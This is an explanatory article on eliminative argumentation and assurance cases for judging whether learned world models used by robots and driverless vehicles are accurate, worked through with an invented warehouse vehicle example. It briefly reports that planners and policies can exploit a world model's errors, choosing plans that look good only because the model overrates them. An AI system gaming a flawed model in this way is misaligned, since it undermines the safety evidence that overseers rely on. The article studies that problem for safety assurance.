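# Eliminative arguments for the accuracy of learned world models

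## Learned world models, assurance cases and reasons for doubt

A learned world model is a computer model, trained on data, that predicts what will happen if a system acts in a certain way. Robots use such models to choose their movements, and developers of driverless cars use them to test driving software on simulated roads. Anyone who relies on these predictions needs a reason to believe them. An eliminative argument provides one by listing the ways in which the claim "this model is accurate enough" might be false, then showing one at a time that they do not hold. The method comes from safety engineering, where practitioners have applied it to operating-system software and air traffic control. Its use on learned world models is still mostly a proposal.

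### Predicting the consequences of an action

A weather forecast does not depend on what the forecaster does next. A world model's forecast does depend on what the system does next, because the model takes a candidate action as one of its inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety research on these systems, describe the prediction in two steps. The model first condenses everything observed and done so far into an internal state. It then gives a probability distribution of the form

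p(next state, next observation, reward, safety cost, event | current state, action)

where "event" covers things like the end of an episode. Feeding the predicted state back in with a further action extends the forecast by another step, so a computer can run a whole sequence of actions forward before anything moves. Many models predict only some of these quantities. MuZero, a system that plans by searching through possible futures, never reconstructs what it would see next and predicts only what its search needs.

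A learned world model's internal state summarizes the history and can omit something important. Two histories may justify the same prediction of reward but differ in whether a person is standing behind a shelf. A physics simulator can have gaps too, but engineers wrote its equations and can usually state the conditions under which the equations hold. A learned model's validity depends on its training data and on how well it generalizes from them, and it does not come with a list of such conditions.

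Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of learned world models. One is planning, in which a controller uses the model while the system is running. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes robot arms that reached, grasped and moved objects this way in two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the robot training data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The controller runs many candidate action sequences through the model and scores each by how closely the predicted outcome matches a picture of the goal. It then executes only the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

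Developers can also train a policy, the component that picks actions, on experience generated by a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. A policy trained this way may never use the world model after deployment, but it can keep any false regularities it learned from the model.

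The remaining use of world models is to evaluate other systems. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) does this for Google's robot policies, and robotaxi companies do it as well. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the company Waabi gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, meant to reflect how closely a robotaxi's real-world driving matches its driving in simulation. Waabi produced the score with its own paired testing method, and one person quoted in the article asks where the ground truth is. This concern is more serious when the same model is used for training and evaluation, which the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats as established, because a test inside that model will reward a policy that has learned to exploit the model's errors.

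### When a guarantee rests on the model

A wrong prediction can cause harm even if every other part works as designed. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. Its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner picks that path, and the robot no longer has time to stop. Planning can also make matters worse than the model's average error would suggest, because a planner searches for the future with the best predicted outcome, and some futures look good only because the model overestimates how good they are.

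This dependence is clearest in a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, the verifier could check which outputs follow from which inputs, but not whether those outputs would harm anyone.

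A proof that holds relative to the world model guarantees nothing about the world if the model is inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification inside the model over n steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, the assured probability is about 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000 and 99.9% if ε is 1 in a million, even though the proof could be identical in both cases.

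The proposal ranks ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model, only assumptions buried in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models they already trust, such as published scientific ones.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited.
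- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

The robot and driving models described above belong at Level 1, or close to it.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. They add that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, that would show that accurate models are possible. This seems their weakest reply, because it shows at most that such a model could exist inside some machine, not that people could obtain it and check it. Their last reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, which is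 right, though the assumptions still need to be defended.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They prefer to trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler, well-understood guards. But they concede that a guard on a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, which is hard without machine learning. Their approach therefore relies less on learned predictions, but it still requires an argument that those predictions are good enough.

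### The assurance case

Safety engineers have a standard form for such arguments, called an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), summarizing the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, describes it as a reasoned, auditable document that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. When the claim concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case is valid. Unlike a folder of test results, an assurance case includes an argument. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) compare it to a trial, where fingerprints and witnesses are not enough to convict someone unless an attorney explains why they bear on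 the charge.

Test results need such an explanation because they support a conclusion only under assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One might infer a failure rate below one in a million miles, provided conditions stay the same. But human drivers may get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The inference would then no longer hold, even though the record of the million miles is accurate.

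A well-known weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually believe the conclusion already. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork recording what they already knew.

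### What a passed test is worth

Eliminative reasoning tries to build the missing suspicion into the argument. A claim gains support only as its author identifies specific reasons it might be false and rules them out. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, accordingly defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

This changes the value of evidence, as a small example in the 2012 report shows. A program consists of four blocks of code, and the claim is that none contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes every execution of its block fail. The claim could therefore be false in four ways, one per block. A single successful test that runs through blocks 1, 2 and 4 removes three of the four doubts but leaves the doubt about block 3. Repeating the same test successfully a thousand more times would add no further support for the claim. Goodenough, Weinstock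 and Klein (2013) write in *Eliminative Induction* that a successful test result is "by itself, meaningless" and acquires a meaning only when somebody can name the doubt it removes.

Such a doubt is called a defeater, and the same paper sorts defeaters into three kinds by what they attack. The example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself, such as the discovery that Tweety is a penguin and so cannot fly. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, such as the discovery that Tweety is a bat, not a bird. This removes the support for the claim without refuting it, since bats can fly. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. Tweety may belong to a species of bird that flies but still be too young, so being a bird does not establish that Tweety can fly.

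The same distinctions apply to a world model. Consider an invented warehouse where the planner of a driverless vehicle relies on version 3.1 of a model that forecasts the positions of people and vehicles two seconds ahead. An episode counts as a failure if the forecast misplaces a person or vehicle by more than 0.5 m. The claim is that, from January to March, there will be fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 independent episodes, and the evidence is a long run of successful tests. Recordings showing that the model misplaces people stepping out from behind pallets, often enough to break the limit, would rebut the claim. If the tests had run on version 3.0, that would undermine the evidence. If they had all taken place at night, in nearly empty aisles, that would undercut the inference from the tests to the day shift, even though every success was genuine. More night-time testing would not resolve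 this doubt. Engineers draw claims, doubts, evidence and inference rules together in a diagram called a confidence map.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method, Assurance 2.0, that gives defeaters a less central role. Its users make a positive argument for the claim and use defeaters to challenge that argument while it is being developed or assessed. A refuted defeater stays in the file only as commentary. In an eliminative argument, the refuted doubts are the support for the claim, so a reader has to look at the list of doubts to see why the claim deserves belief.

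### From Bacon to software engineering

Francis Bacon first put forward eliminative induction, the idea that a hypothesis gains support as inquirers rule out reasons for doubting it. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this idea into a formal theory, as Isaac Levi recounts in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (2008), a memoir for the British Academy. In *The Implications of Induction* (1970), Cohen measured support by the ranked series of tests that a hypothesis survives. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), he compared this "Baconian" probability with the familiar kind, which he named after Pascal. David Schum applied the approach to the general study of evidence. In 2012, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute brought it to assurance cases, combining it with work on everyday argument that began with Stephen Toulmin in 1958.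 The rebutting and undercutting kinds of defeater come from John Pollock, and Henry Prakken drew attention to the undermining kind. By 2015 the institute was calling the method "eliminative argumentation". In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other machines, describes adding eliminative reasoning to its own assurance cases and credits it with casting "a harsh, cold light" on them.

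### The missing example

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an eliminative argument about a learned world model. Diemert and colleagues apply the method to part of an air traffic control system. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about using software to judge the quality of defeaters that language models generate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a hypothetical case that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. It suggests one further defeater, that the case considers only monetary harm. None of the three works argues that a world model is accurate.

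The closest related work takes a different form, a ladder of five levels for world models that judge other systems. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, where they observe that nobody has applied the existing procedures for accrediting simulators to a generative world model. At L0 the model's video merely looks plausible. At L1 different actions lead to different outcomes. At L2 the developer declares the conditions and time horizon within which predictions hold, and the model rejects inputs from outside them. L3 requires a way to distinguish the simulator's failures from those of the policy under test, and L4 requires a measured correlation between results in simulation and in reality. They tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, against the lower levels and found that the one with better visual quality was worse at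 following actions. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that good-looking video does not guarantee a correct response to steering.

Each rung of the ladder suggests a doubt that an eliminative argument would have to address, so the ladder is a reasonable place to start one. But the ladder fixes in advance what evidence to collect for any model, whereas an eliminative argument starts from the reasons a particular model might fail in a particular place. Oefinger and colleagues also leave open whether their five levels are jointly sufficient, and have so far tried only L0, L1 and the time-horizon part of L2.

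## Stating an accuracy claim that evidence could refute

The claim "this world model is accurate" is too vague to argue for, because no observation would refute it. For example, in the simplest test of LeWorldModel, a small world model, a planner steers a dot through the door between two rooms. Its developers published two conflicting descriptions of this test, and Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, ran their released model under both. The planner reached 84% of goals 25 video frames ahead and 14% of goals 100 frames ahead. When Singh changed only how the test constructs its goals, success on the same fifty episodes fell from 84% to 8%. The model was the same throughout, so these results could be cited both for and against its accuracy.

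The word "accuracy" also covers very different measurements. In *World Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list game scores, accident rates, distances between predicted and actual paths, and statistical scores of video realism. They also show two frames of a generated driving scene. Each frame looks plausible alone, but several parked cars vanish between them.

An eliminative argument cannot start from so loose a claim, because its defenders can answer any doubt by saying that they meant something else.

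### The parts of a claim

A refutable claim fixes seven things: the model version, the operating domain, the questions the model will have to answer, how far ahead it predicts, the error measure with its tolerance, the failure rate, and the period of validity. For the invented warehouse, the full claim reads:

> Version 3.1 forecasts where people and vehicles in this warehouse will be two seconds later, given the actions that the vehicle's current planner selects. From January to March, it will misplace at least one of them by more than 0.5 m in fewer than 1 in 1,000 independent episodes.

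Each part excludes a way for a false claim to pass.

| Part | Warehouse wording | What could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.1 | Good results from version 3.0 hide errors that retraining introduced |
| Operating domain | This warehouse, on every shift | Tests in wide, empty aisles stand in for the crowded loading bay |
| Questions | Actions that the present planner selects | The model is right about the cautious routes of human drivers and wrong about the tighter ones the planner prefers |
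| Horizon | Two seconds ahead | The model passes at half a second, when people have barely moved |
| Error measure and tolerance | No person or vehicle misplaced by more than 0.5 m | Good forecasts for parked vehicles hide a person placed 2 m from where they really are |
| Failure rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 independent episodes | "Rarely fails" survives a failure in every 50 episodes |
| Period | January to March | The claim carries over to April, after staff have moved the shelves |

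The questions need the most care. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examined neural networks that had learned from taxi rides in Manhattan and were very good at finding short routes. Their performance fell when detours forced them off their chosen route. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also studied Manhattan and found that every model it tested chose a legal next turn 100% of the time, although their internal street maps differed in quality. "Accurate at predicting the next legal turn" was therefore true of all of them, but it revealed little about how well they would perform when a road was closed.

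A world model also has to predict what would happen if the system took a given action, which can differ from what usually happens next. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that recordings can settle what an action would lead to only if they contain enough of the relevant actions and no hidden factor influenced both the actions and their outcomes. Suppose the warehouse's human drivers always sounded the horn at blind corners, but the logs left this out. A model trained on those logs would learn that people step back when a vehicle approaches. It would predict the logged drives well but fail on a vehicle that stays silent.

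The warehouse claim covers the actions the planner *selects* because a model can be well calibrated over all plans and still overconfident about the chosen ones if the planner tends to choose plans the model overrates. Yu and colleagues looked through roughly forty studies that use world models for decisions and found essentially none that measured the gap between predicted and real outcomes for actions optimized against the model. Restricting the claim to selected actions also makes it easier to test, because the vehicle carries them out and somebody can check the forecast. However, the claim does not cover rejected routes, so the planner may reject a safer route because the model wrongly predicted a person in the way.

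The horizon matters because accuracy over one step does not guarantee accuracy over many. Singh compared three versions of LeWorldModel whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. For nearby goals, versions with lower error succeeded more often. For distant goals, the two most accurate versions ended up farther from the goal than random actions would have, and the least accurate version planned best. These results come from one simple environment, with a single training run each. But *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) also reports models with similar one-step errors whose five-step plans differed substantially in quality.

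In the warehouse, an "episode" is one forecast, which the operator compares with the positions that ceiling cameras record two seconds later. Wang and colleagues call such a source of truth an evaluation oracle, and ask researchers to name it with every result because it can also be wrong. A person missing from the forecast counts as misplaced, since otherwise a model could improve its score by losing track of people. Episodes must also be independent, because ten forecasts about the same person within one second give little more information than one. The section on the main doubts covers how many independent successes the claim requires.

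Judging the failure rate requires knowing how often the vehicle faces such episodes. At 5,000 a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows almost five failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what else would stop the vehicle.

### Why average error is a poor target

A model with a low average error can still exceed the tolerance too often, although a claim about average error would be simpler and developers usually train and compare world models by it. Suppose one warehouse model misses by 5 cm in 990 of 1,000 episodes and by 5 m in the other ten, for an average error of about 10 cm. A second model always misses by 30 cm. Its average error is three times as large, but it never exceeds the 0.5 m tolerance, while the first model exceeds it more than ten times as often as the claim allows.

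Training can push a model towards the wrong kind of accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how systems learn to act from rewards, explains that a model with limited capacity may concentrate on background pixels at the expense of small moving objects, because predicting the background correctly reduces the average error more. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identified the general problem that developers train a model for prediction but then use it for control, and improving one need not improve the other.

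*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world's state, and six of them are irrelevant to the task. The researchers added noise to the model's predictions, either mostly on the relevant numbers or only on the irrelevant ones, and matched the total error in the two cases to within 1%. The planner reached the goal 37% of the time when the noise was mostly on relevant numbers and 97% of the time when it was only on irrelevant ones.

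Larger models show a similar but weaker pattern. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the planner's choices improved significantly in only 7. In a cube-moving task, error fell by 23% and the planner changed 80% of its choices, yet only 13% of them got better and 16% got worse. This happened because a planner only compares candidates, so an error that makes them all look better or worse by the same amount doesn't change its choice. Much of the error that training removed was of this kind.

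### Errors that change a decision

These results suggest counting an error only when it affects what the system does. Wang and colleagues define a decision-critical error this way. Let M be a reference model and M′ the model under examination, z the current internal state, and A the set of plans under consideration. Let G list the safety-relevant facts that follow from a model: which plans are feasible, how the safest ones rank, which action the planner selects. Then

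DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the warehouse planner may pass a person only if at least 1 m of clearance remains. If the true clearance is 2.0 m and the model predicts 2.6 m, the 0.6 m error exceeds the tolerance but is not decision-critical, because the planner would pass at either clearance. If the true clearance is 0.8 m and the model predicts 1.1 m, the planner passes when it should have waited. This error is decision-critical, even though it is only 0.3 m and the episode counts as a success.

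The 0.5 m tolerance is useful only if the planner's rules allow for it. If the planner requires 1.5 m of predicted clearance, a person whose predicted position is off by up to 0.5 m still has at least 1 m, provided the vehicle's own position is right. Developers should base the tolerance on such a calculation rather than on the accuracy the model already achieves.

The main obstacle to stating the claim directly in terms of decision-critical error is M. The formula compares two models, and a working warehouse has no trusted reference for what would have followed from every plan. Wang and colleagues suggest running the same candidate plans through the learned model and an independent simulator or controlled testbed, but the result then depends partly on whether the simulator is right. It also depends on what goes into G. They include the minimum predicted safety margin, but almost any error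 will change this number slightly, so the formula, taken literally, would flag nearly every error. It would be better to enter only whether the margin is above 1 m. The formula also gives the same value of 1 to a harmless swap between two good plans and to a fatal swap, so Wang and colleagues want the value reported together with the relation that changed and the real outcome.

An average error that gives more weight to the parts of the state that matter can still hide a failure to predict the one event on which success depends. Wang, Fan and Huang tested such a measure on 55 models. Its rank correlation with planning success was −0.84, against −0.25 for total error, where −1 would mean that more error always went with less success. But most of the 55 were models with artificial noise. Among the seven that had learned from data, the one with the lowest weighted error reached the goal 4% of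 the time. Another learned model was trained on data in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average error was small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards, so its planner never got through the door.

A safe planner must also recognize when no candidate plan is acceptable. An error shared by every plan may not affect which plan looks best, as Lu and colleagues found, but it can make plans that are all dangerous look acceptable. The planner would then choose the best of them when it should have stopped. This is a reason to keep feasibility in G and an absolute tolerance in the warehouse claim.

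### Four levels of evidence

The warehouse claim is about forecasts, and it would be easy to read it as a claim about collisions. Wang and colleagues separate four levels at which evidence can bear on safety:

- **Model:** whether the forecasts, and the uncertainty attached to them, match what happens.
- **Planning:** whether the planner makes the same safety-relevant choices with this model as it would with a trusted reference.
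- **Behavior:** what happens when the system acts, including collisions, near misses and emergency stops.
- **Operational:** whether safety lasts in use, through alarms, interventions, updates and recovery from faults.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, because each level adds components that can fail. The model may forecast a person's position correctly while the planner's scoring includes no penalty for passing close to them. The planner may choose well, but the brakes may respond late. A vehicle may complete a month of trials without a collision, and an update may then leave its alarm threshold too high.

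A month without collisions does not show that the forecasts are good either, because warehouse staff might have learned to move out of the way.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a template. A complete claim states the operating assumptions and version, what the method changes, the metric and test distribution, and the deepest level at which anyone has demonstrated a consequence. If a field is missing, they mark the claim incomplete rather than fill the gap by interpretation. Because they designed the template to summarize research results, it has no field for a maximum failure rate or an end date, both of which a claim about a model in use needs. The last field is the valuable addition. For the warehouse, it would read "model level", so a manager could see that the claim alone does not justify letting the vehicle drive among people.

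Evidence for one claim about a world model does not necessarily support another. Yu and colleagues describe a recurring "claim/evidence mismatch" in the literature, in which researchers present one kind of evidence, such as realistic video, for a stronger conclusion, such as usefulness for control. They distinguish six claims about world models, including that a model predicts plausible video, that it ranks control policies correctly and that planning with it succeeds.

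### Fidelity, adequacy or bounds

The wording of an accuracy claim depends on what "accurate enough" means. The most ambitious target is fidelity to the true dynamics, which requires the model to predict correctly for every query. Such a model would serve every planner and every task, but no learned model achieves this. Calling a model "nearly faithful" does not specify which errors remain or whether a planner will find them.

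*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this worry precise by calling a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. Over the set of all policies that may change with time, any model that fails to reproduce the true ranking exactly will reverse some pair, unless it rates all policies as equal. The reversed pair may differ by very little in practice, so not every imperfect model is dangerous. The paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which reversals above a chosen size cannot occur. But without a stated limit and horizon, a model's closeness to the truth offers little protection against a planner that searches widely.

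A claim that a model is adequate for one task is more modest. Under the principle of value equivalence, two models are equivalent if they give the same results in the calculations used to evaluate a chosen set of policies, even if they differ in other ways. MuZero follows a similar idea and predicts only what its search needs. A claim of adequacy does not cover anything the task's reward ignores, which may include safety, and it no longer applies when the task changes. Wang, Fan and Huang took a model that was unreliable about a color signal irrelevant to its original task. They gave the same model a new task in the same grid world, where the signal showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard, and success fell from 97% to 82%.

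The remaining option is a conservative bound, where the model predicts a set of outcomes that is certain to contain the actual one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this over-approximation where it is feasible, particularly for people, whose behavior is too complex to predict both precisely and transparently. The model would specify a range of actions a person might take, and the verifier would check the plan against all of them. In the warehouse, someone who walks at up to 1.5 m per second could be anywhere within 3 m of their starting point after two seconds. A plan that avoids that whole area is safe if the person never exceeds the assumed speed.

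Such a bound can be true but useless, because in a 4 m aisle the circle around one worker would leave the vehicle nowhere to go. Narrower bounds have to come from data, and they need their own evidence. Wang and colleagues note that statistical prediction intervals rely on new cases resembling the old ones, and that intervals with the right coverage on average may fail in rare, dangerous situations.

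The warehouse claim combines the last two targets. It covers only the positions that one planner needs, and it limits their error to 0.5 m, with rare exceptions. This makes the claim testable without making the vehicle immobile. But it doesn't limit the size of the error in those exceptions, so placing a person 6 m from their true position counts as one failure, just as placing them 0.6 m away does. If the larger error is much more dangerous, the operator needs a separate claim about it, with a lower permitted rate.

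## Laying out the argument as claims, doubts and inference rules

Once a claim is precise enough to refute, its author can collect reasons to doubt it. A plain list of these doubts soon becomes confusing, because some concern the model, others the tests, and others what the tests prove. A confidence map arranges the doubts in a tree under the claim and attaches each one to the part of the argument it challenges.

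### A map for a keypad

Goodenough and colleagues presented the notation in 2013 using the example of a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. One claim is that the keypad markings are unambiguous. Experts reviewing the design might find an ambiguity, or usage logs might contain entry errors caused by unclear markings. Either discovery would contradict the claim, so both appear on the map as rebutting defeaters, labelled R and beginning with "Unless". The map places a design review that found no ambiguities under the first defeater and a set of logs with no user errors under the second.

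Unlike an ordinary assurance case, the map goes on to give reasons why this evidence might be worthless. The experts may have reviewed a design that is no longer current, and the logs may be inaccurate. These reasons are called undermining defeaters, and they are labelled UM and begin with "But". The map also states its inference rules (IR), such as "If the logs show no user errors, the markings are unambiguous". Exceptions to a rule are called undercutting defeaters (UC). For this rule, there may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity, or the users or their working conditions may have been atypical.

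Goodenough and colleagues counted the doubt about the number of trials as eliminated and left the other two exceptions open. A manager who can fund only one more study can therefore see that it should be a trial with typical users in typical conditions, not a second design review.

### Building a map

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write the claim at the top, complete with version, domain, tolerance and the rest.
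2. Attach rebutting doubts by asking what would show that the claim is false.
3. Under each doubt, put the evidence that would refute it.
4. Write out the inference rule that leads from this evidence to the claim.
5. Attach undermining doubts to the evidence and undercutting doubts to the rule.
6. Replace any doubt that is too general to check with more specific ones, and answer those in the same way.
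7. End a branch when no further doubt about it is credible.

Goodenough and colleagues advise collecting doubts before considering how to eliminate them. An author who starts from the evidence already available tends to list only the doubts that this evidence can eliminate. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, observe that the search for defeaters lacks structure, and sort real examples into seven broad categories. An author can use such categories as prompts in the second and fifth steps.

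The fourth step is easy to skip because an ordinary assurance case shows the inference rule only as an arrow. Writing the rule out shows whether it has exceptions. Some rules have none, such as the one in the four-block program that Goodenough and colleagues used in 2012, where a block that has run successfully has no egregious error, by definition. But the next rule up, from "no block has an egregious error" to "the program has none", has an exception, because someone may have overlooked a block. Any argument that works through a list raises a similar doubt, because the list may be incomplete.

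Goodenough illustrates the sixth step with a program that a tool has scanned for coding errors. The doubt "But the scan overlooked some errors" is too vague to investigate. It could be true because the tool cannot detect certain errors, someone used it incorrectly, a reviewer dismissed a warning about a real error, or part of the code was never scanned. Each cause needs a different check. None of these checks would address the undercutting doubt that the program has faults no such scan can find, such as timing errors or a mistaken specification.

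Anyone can go on raising doubts forever, so the author of an argument must judge when to stop. In the 2013 notation, a shaded circle ends a branch. Diemert and colleagues use three marks: "OK" for evidence they accept without further doubt, "Res" for a doubt that remains, and "UNA" for evidence that is not yet available. An "OK" doesn't show whether the author ran out of credible doubts or just stopped looking for them, but a reviewer who disagrees with it can attach a new doubt there.

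Sometimes the evidence contradicts the claim it was meant to support. Suppose tests show that the warehouse model loses track of people in the loading bay. Under Goodenough's list of responses, the developers could fix the model, restrict the claim to the rest of the warehouse, or show that the reported failures were not failures. They could also accept the result and reopen a doubt they had marked as refuted. Fixing the model produces a new version, and the old claim and its tests do not automatically apply to it.

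### An earlier argument about a model's credibility

The nearest precedent for a map about a world model is Goodenough and Weinstock's *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (2015), which studies claims about a real system that rest on a proof about a model of it. Their simplest example is a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. Pythagoras' theorem proves that the third side of the ideal triangle is 5. Applying this result to the physical triangle requires a further rule, which they call "inference to reality". The rule fails if the model is not credible, for instance because the physical triangle does not lie flat or its measurements differ too much from the ideal ones.

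The target was 99% confidence that the third side of the triangle was within 0.02 of 5. Allowing for errors of up to 0.02 in each measured side and one degree in the angle reduced the confidence to 66%, even though the proof was perfect. Most of the uncertainty comes from the angle, so measuring it more precisely would raise confidence far more than rechecking the proof.

In another example, Goodenough and Weinstock use a proof about a model of authentication software to argue that nobody can start an engine without authentication. One reason they give for trusting the model is that a tool derived it from the actual code. A learned model of a warehouse can't be derived this way, because no code determines how people move around, so we have to judge its credibility mainly by comparing its forecasts with outcomes. "Unless the model is not credible" is one of several doubts on their map, but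 the argument about the warehouse model is entirely about this doubt.

### The warehouse map

The map for the invented warehouse ends in six doubts, numbered here for later use. In words, it looks like this:

- Claim: from January to March, version 3.1 fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 independent episodes.
  - Doubt 1 (rebutting): unless failures occur in testing. Evidence against it: a log of ordinary test episodes. *Refuted.*
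  - Doubt 3 (rebutting): unless people hidden behind racks are predicted absent. Evidence against it: a log of staged episodes with hidden people. *Refuted.*
  - Evidence that both logs rely on: positions recorded by the ceiling cameras.
    - Doubt 2 (undermining): but the positions used for scoring were wrong. Evidence against it: a check with a separate measuring instrument. *Refuted.*
  - Inference rule: if the model passes these tests, it will meet the claim in use.
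    - Doubt 4 (undercutting): unless the planner asks about situations the tests did not cover. Evidence against it: a comparison of the planner's questions with the test episodes. *Refuted.*
    - Doubt 5 (undercutting): unless the warehouse has changed since testing. *Open.*
    - Doubt 6 (undercutting): unless not every way of being wrong was identified. *Open.*

Doubt 1 is worded more strictly than the claim requires. A rebutting doubt that proves true should make the claim false, but a single test failure would not do that, because the claim allows almost one failure in 1,000 episodes. The operator words the doubt strictly because the planned test allows no failures. After one failure, the operator would have to run a longer test or give up the claim.

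Both logs depend on the ceiling cameras, so the map shows the camera record once, with the doubt about scoring beneath it. An author could instead draw a copy of that doubt under each log. Goodenough and colleagues count only the doubts nearest the ends of the branches, so the two copies would replace doubts 1 and 3 as endpoints, leaving five endpoints instead of six. The reasoning would be the same, which is a reason to be cautious about the score of 4|6 ("four out of six") that eliminative argumentation gives this map.

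Doubt 5 is open because the tests took place in December and nobody has since checked whether staff moved the racks. If they did, the operator cannot infer from the December tests that the model is accurate in the new layout. It may well be accurate there, and every recorded success remains genuine.

Doubt 6 is the only one that no test of the model can refute, because it concerns the people who compiled the list. Evidence against it has to be about how they searched.

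### Arguing positively, with defeaters as challenges

So far, the warehouse claim draws its support from refuted doubts. Assurance 2.0 starts from positive reasons instead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask authors to divide a claim into subclaims that, if true, guarantee it. This usually requires a sideclaim, such as the claim that the subclaims cover everything relevant. Each step then has the form

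subclaims and sideclaim ⇒ parent claim

A positive version of the warehouse argument might have these subclaims: the model passed both the ordinary and the staged tests, the scoring was right, the tests covered the planner's questions, and the warehouse has not changed. The sideclaim would be that nothing else could push the failure rate in use up to the limit. Together these restate the six doubts as positive claims, with doubt 6 as the sideclaim. If the author cannot yet justify a sideclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest entering "something missing here" as a placeholder and leaving it unsupported as a reminder of the gap.

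Bloomfield and colleagues assess every claim as true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, unless the author has designated and justified it as an assumption. A parent claim is true if all its subclaims and its sideclaim are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. People must judge whether each step makes sense, and the software only works out what follows from their judgments.

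Defeaters enter as objections that anyone can attach to any part of this argument. Each makes a claim of its own, which gets one of the same three assessments. An ordinary defeater merely calls something into question, while an exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it points to. Their effects differ:

| Assessment of the defeater | Effect of an ordinary defeater on the claim | Effect of an exact defeater on the claim |
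|---|---|---|
| False | None, as if the defeater were absent | True |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| True | Unsupported | False |

An ordinary defeater that nobody has investigated is unsupported, so attaching one makes the claim it affects unsupported, regardless of the evidence for that claim. Every claim above it, up to the top claim, then becomes unsupported too. In the warehouse example, the defeater "the racks may have moved" would attach to the subclaim that nothing has changed. Even if the model has passed a million tests, the top claim would be unsupported until someone checks whether the racks have moved.

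The top claim may still be true, however, because a reason for believing a claim can fail without the claim being false. If the warehouse has changed, the argument from the December tests fails, but the model may still forecast well. Concluding that it forecasts badly would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which presents a positive case, similarly describes its unresolved defeaters as places that need more evidence or argument, not as signs that the case will fail.

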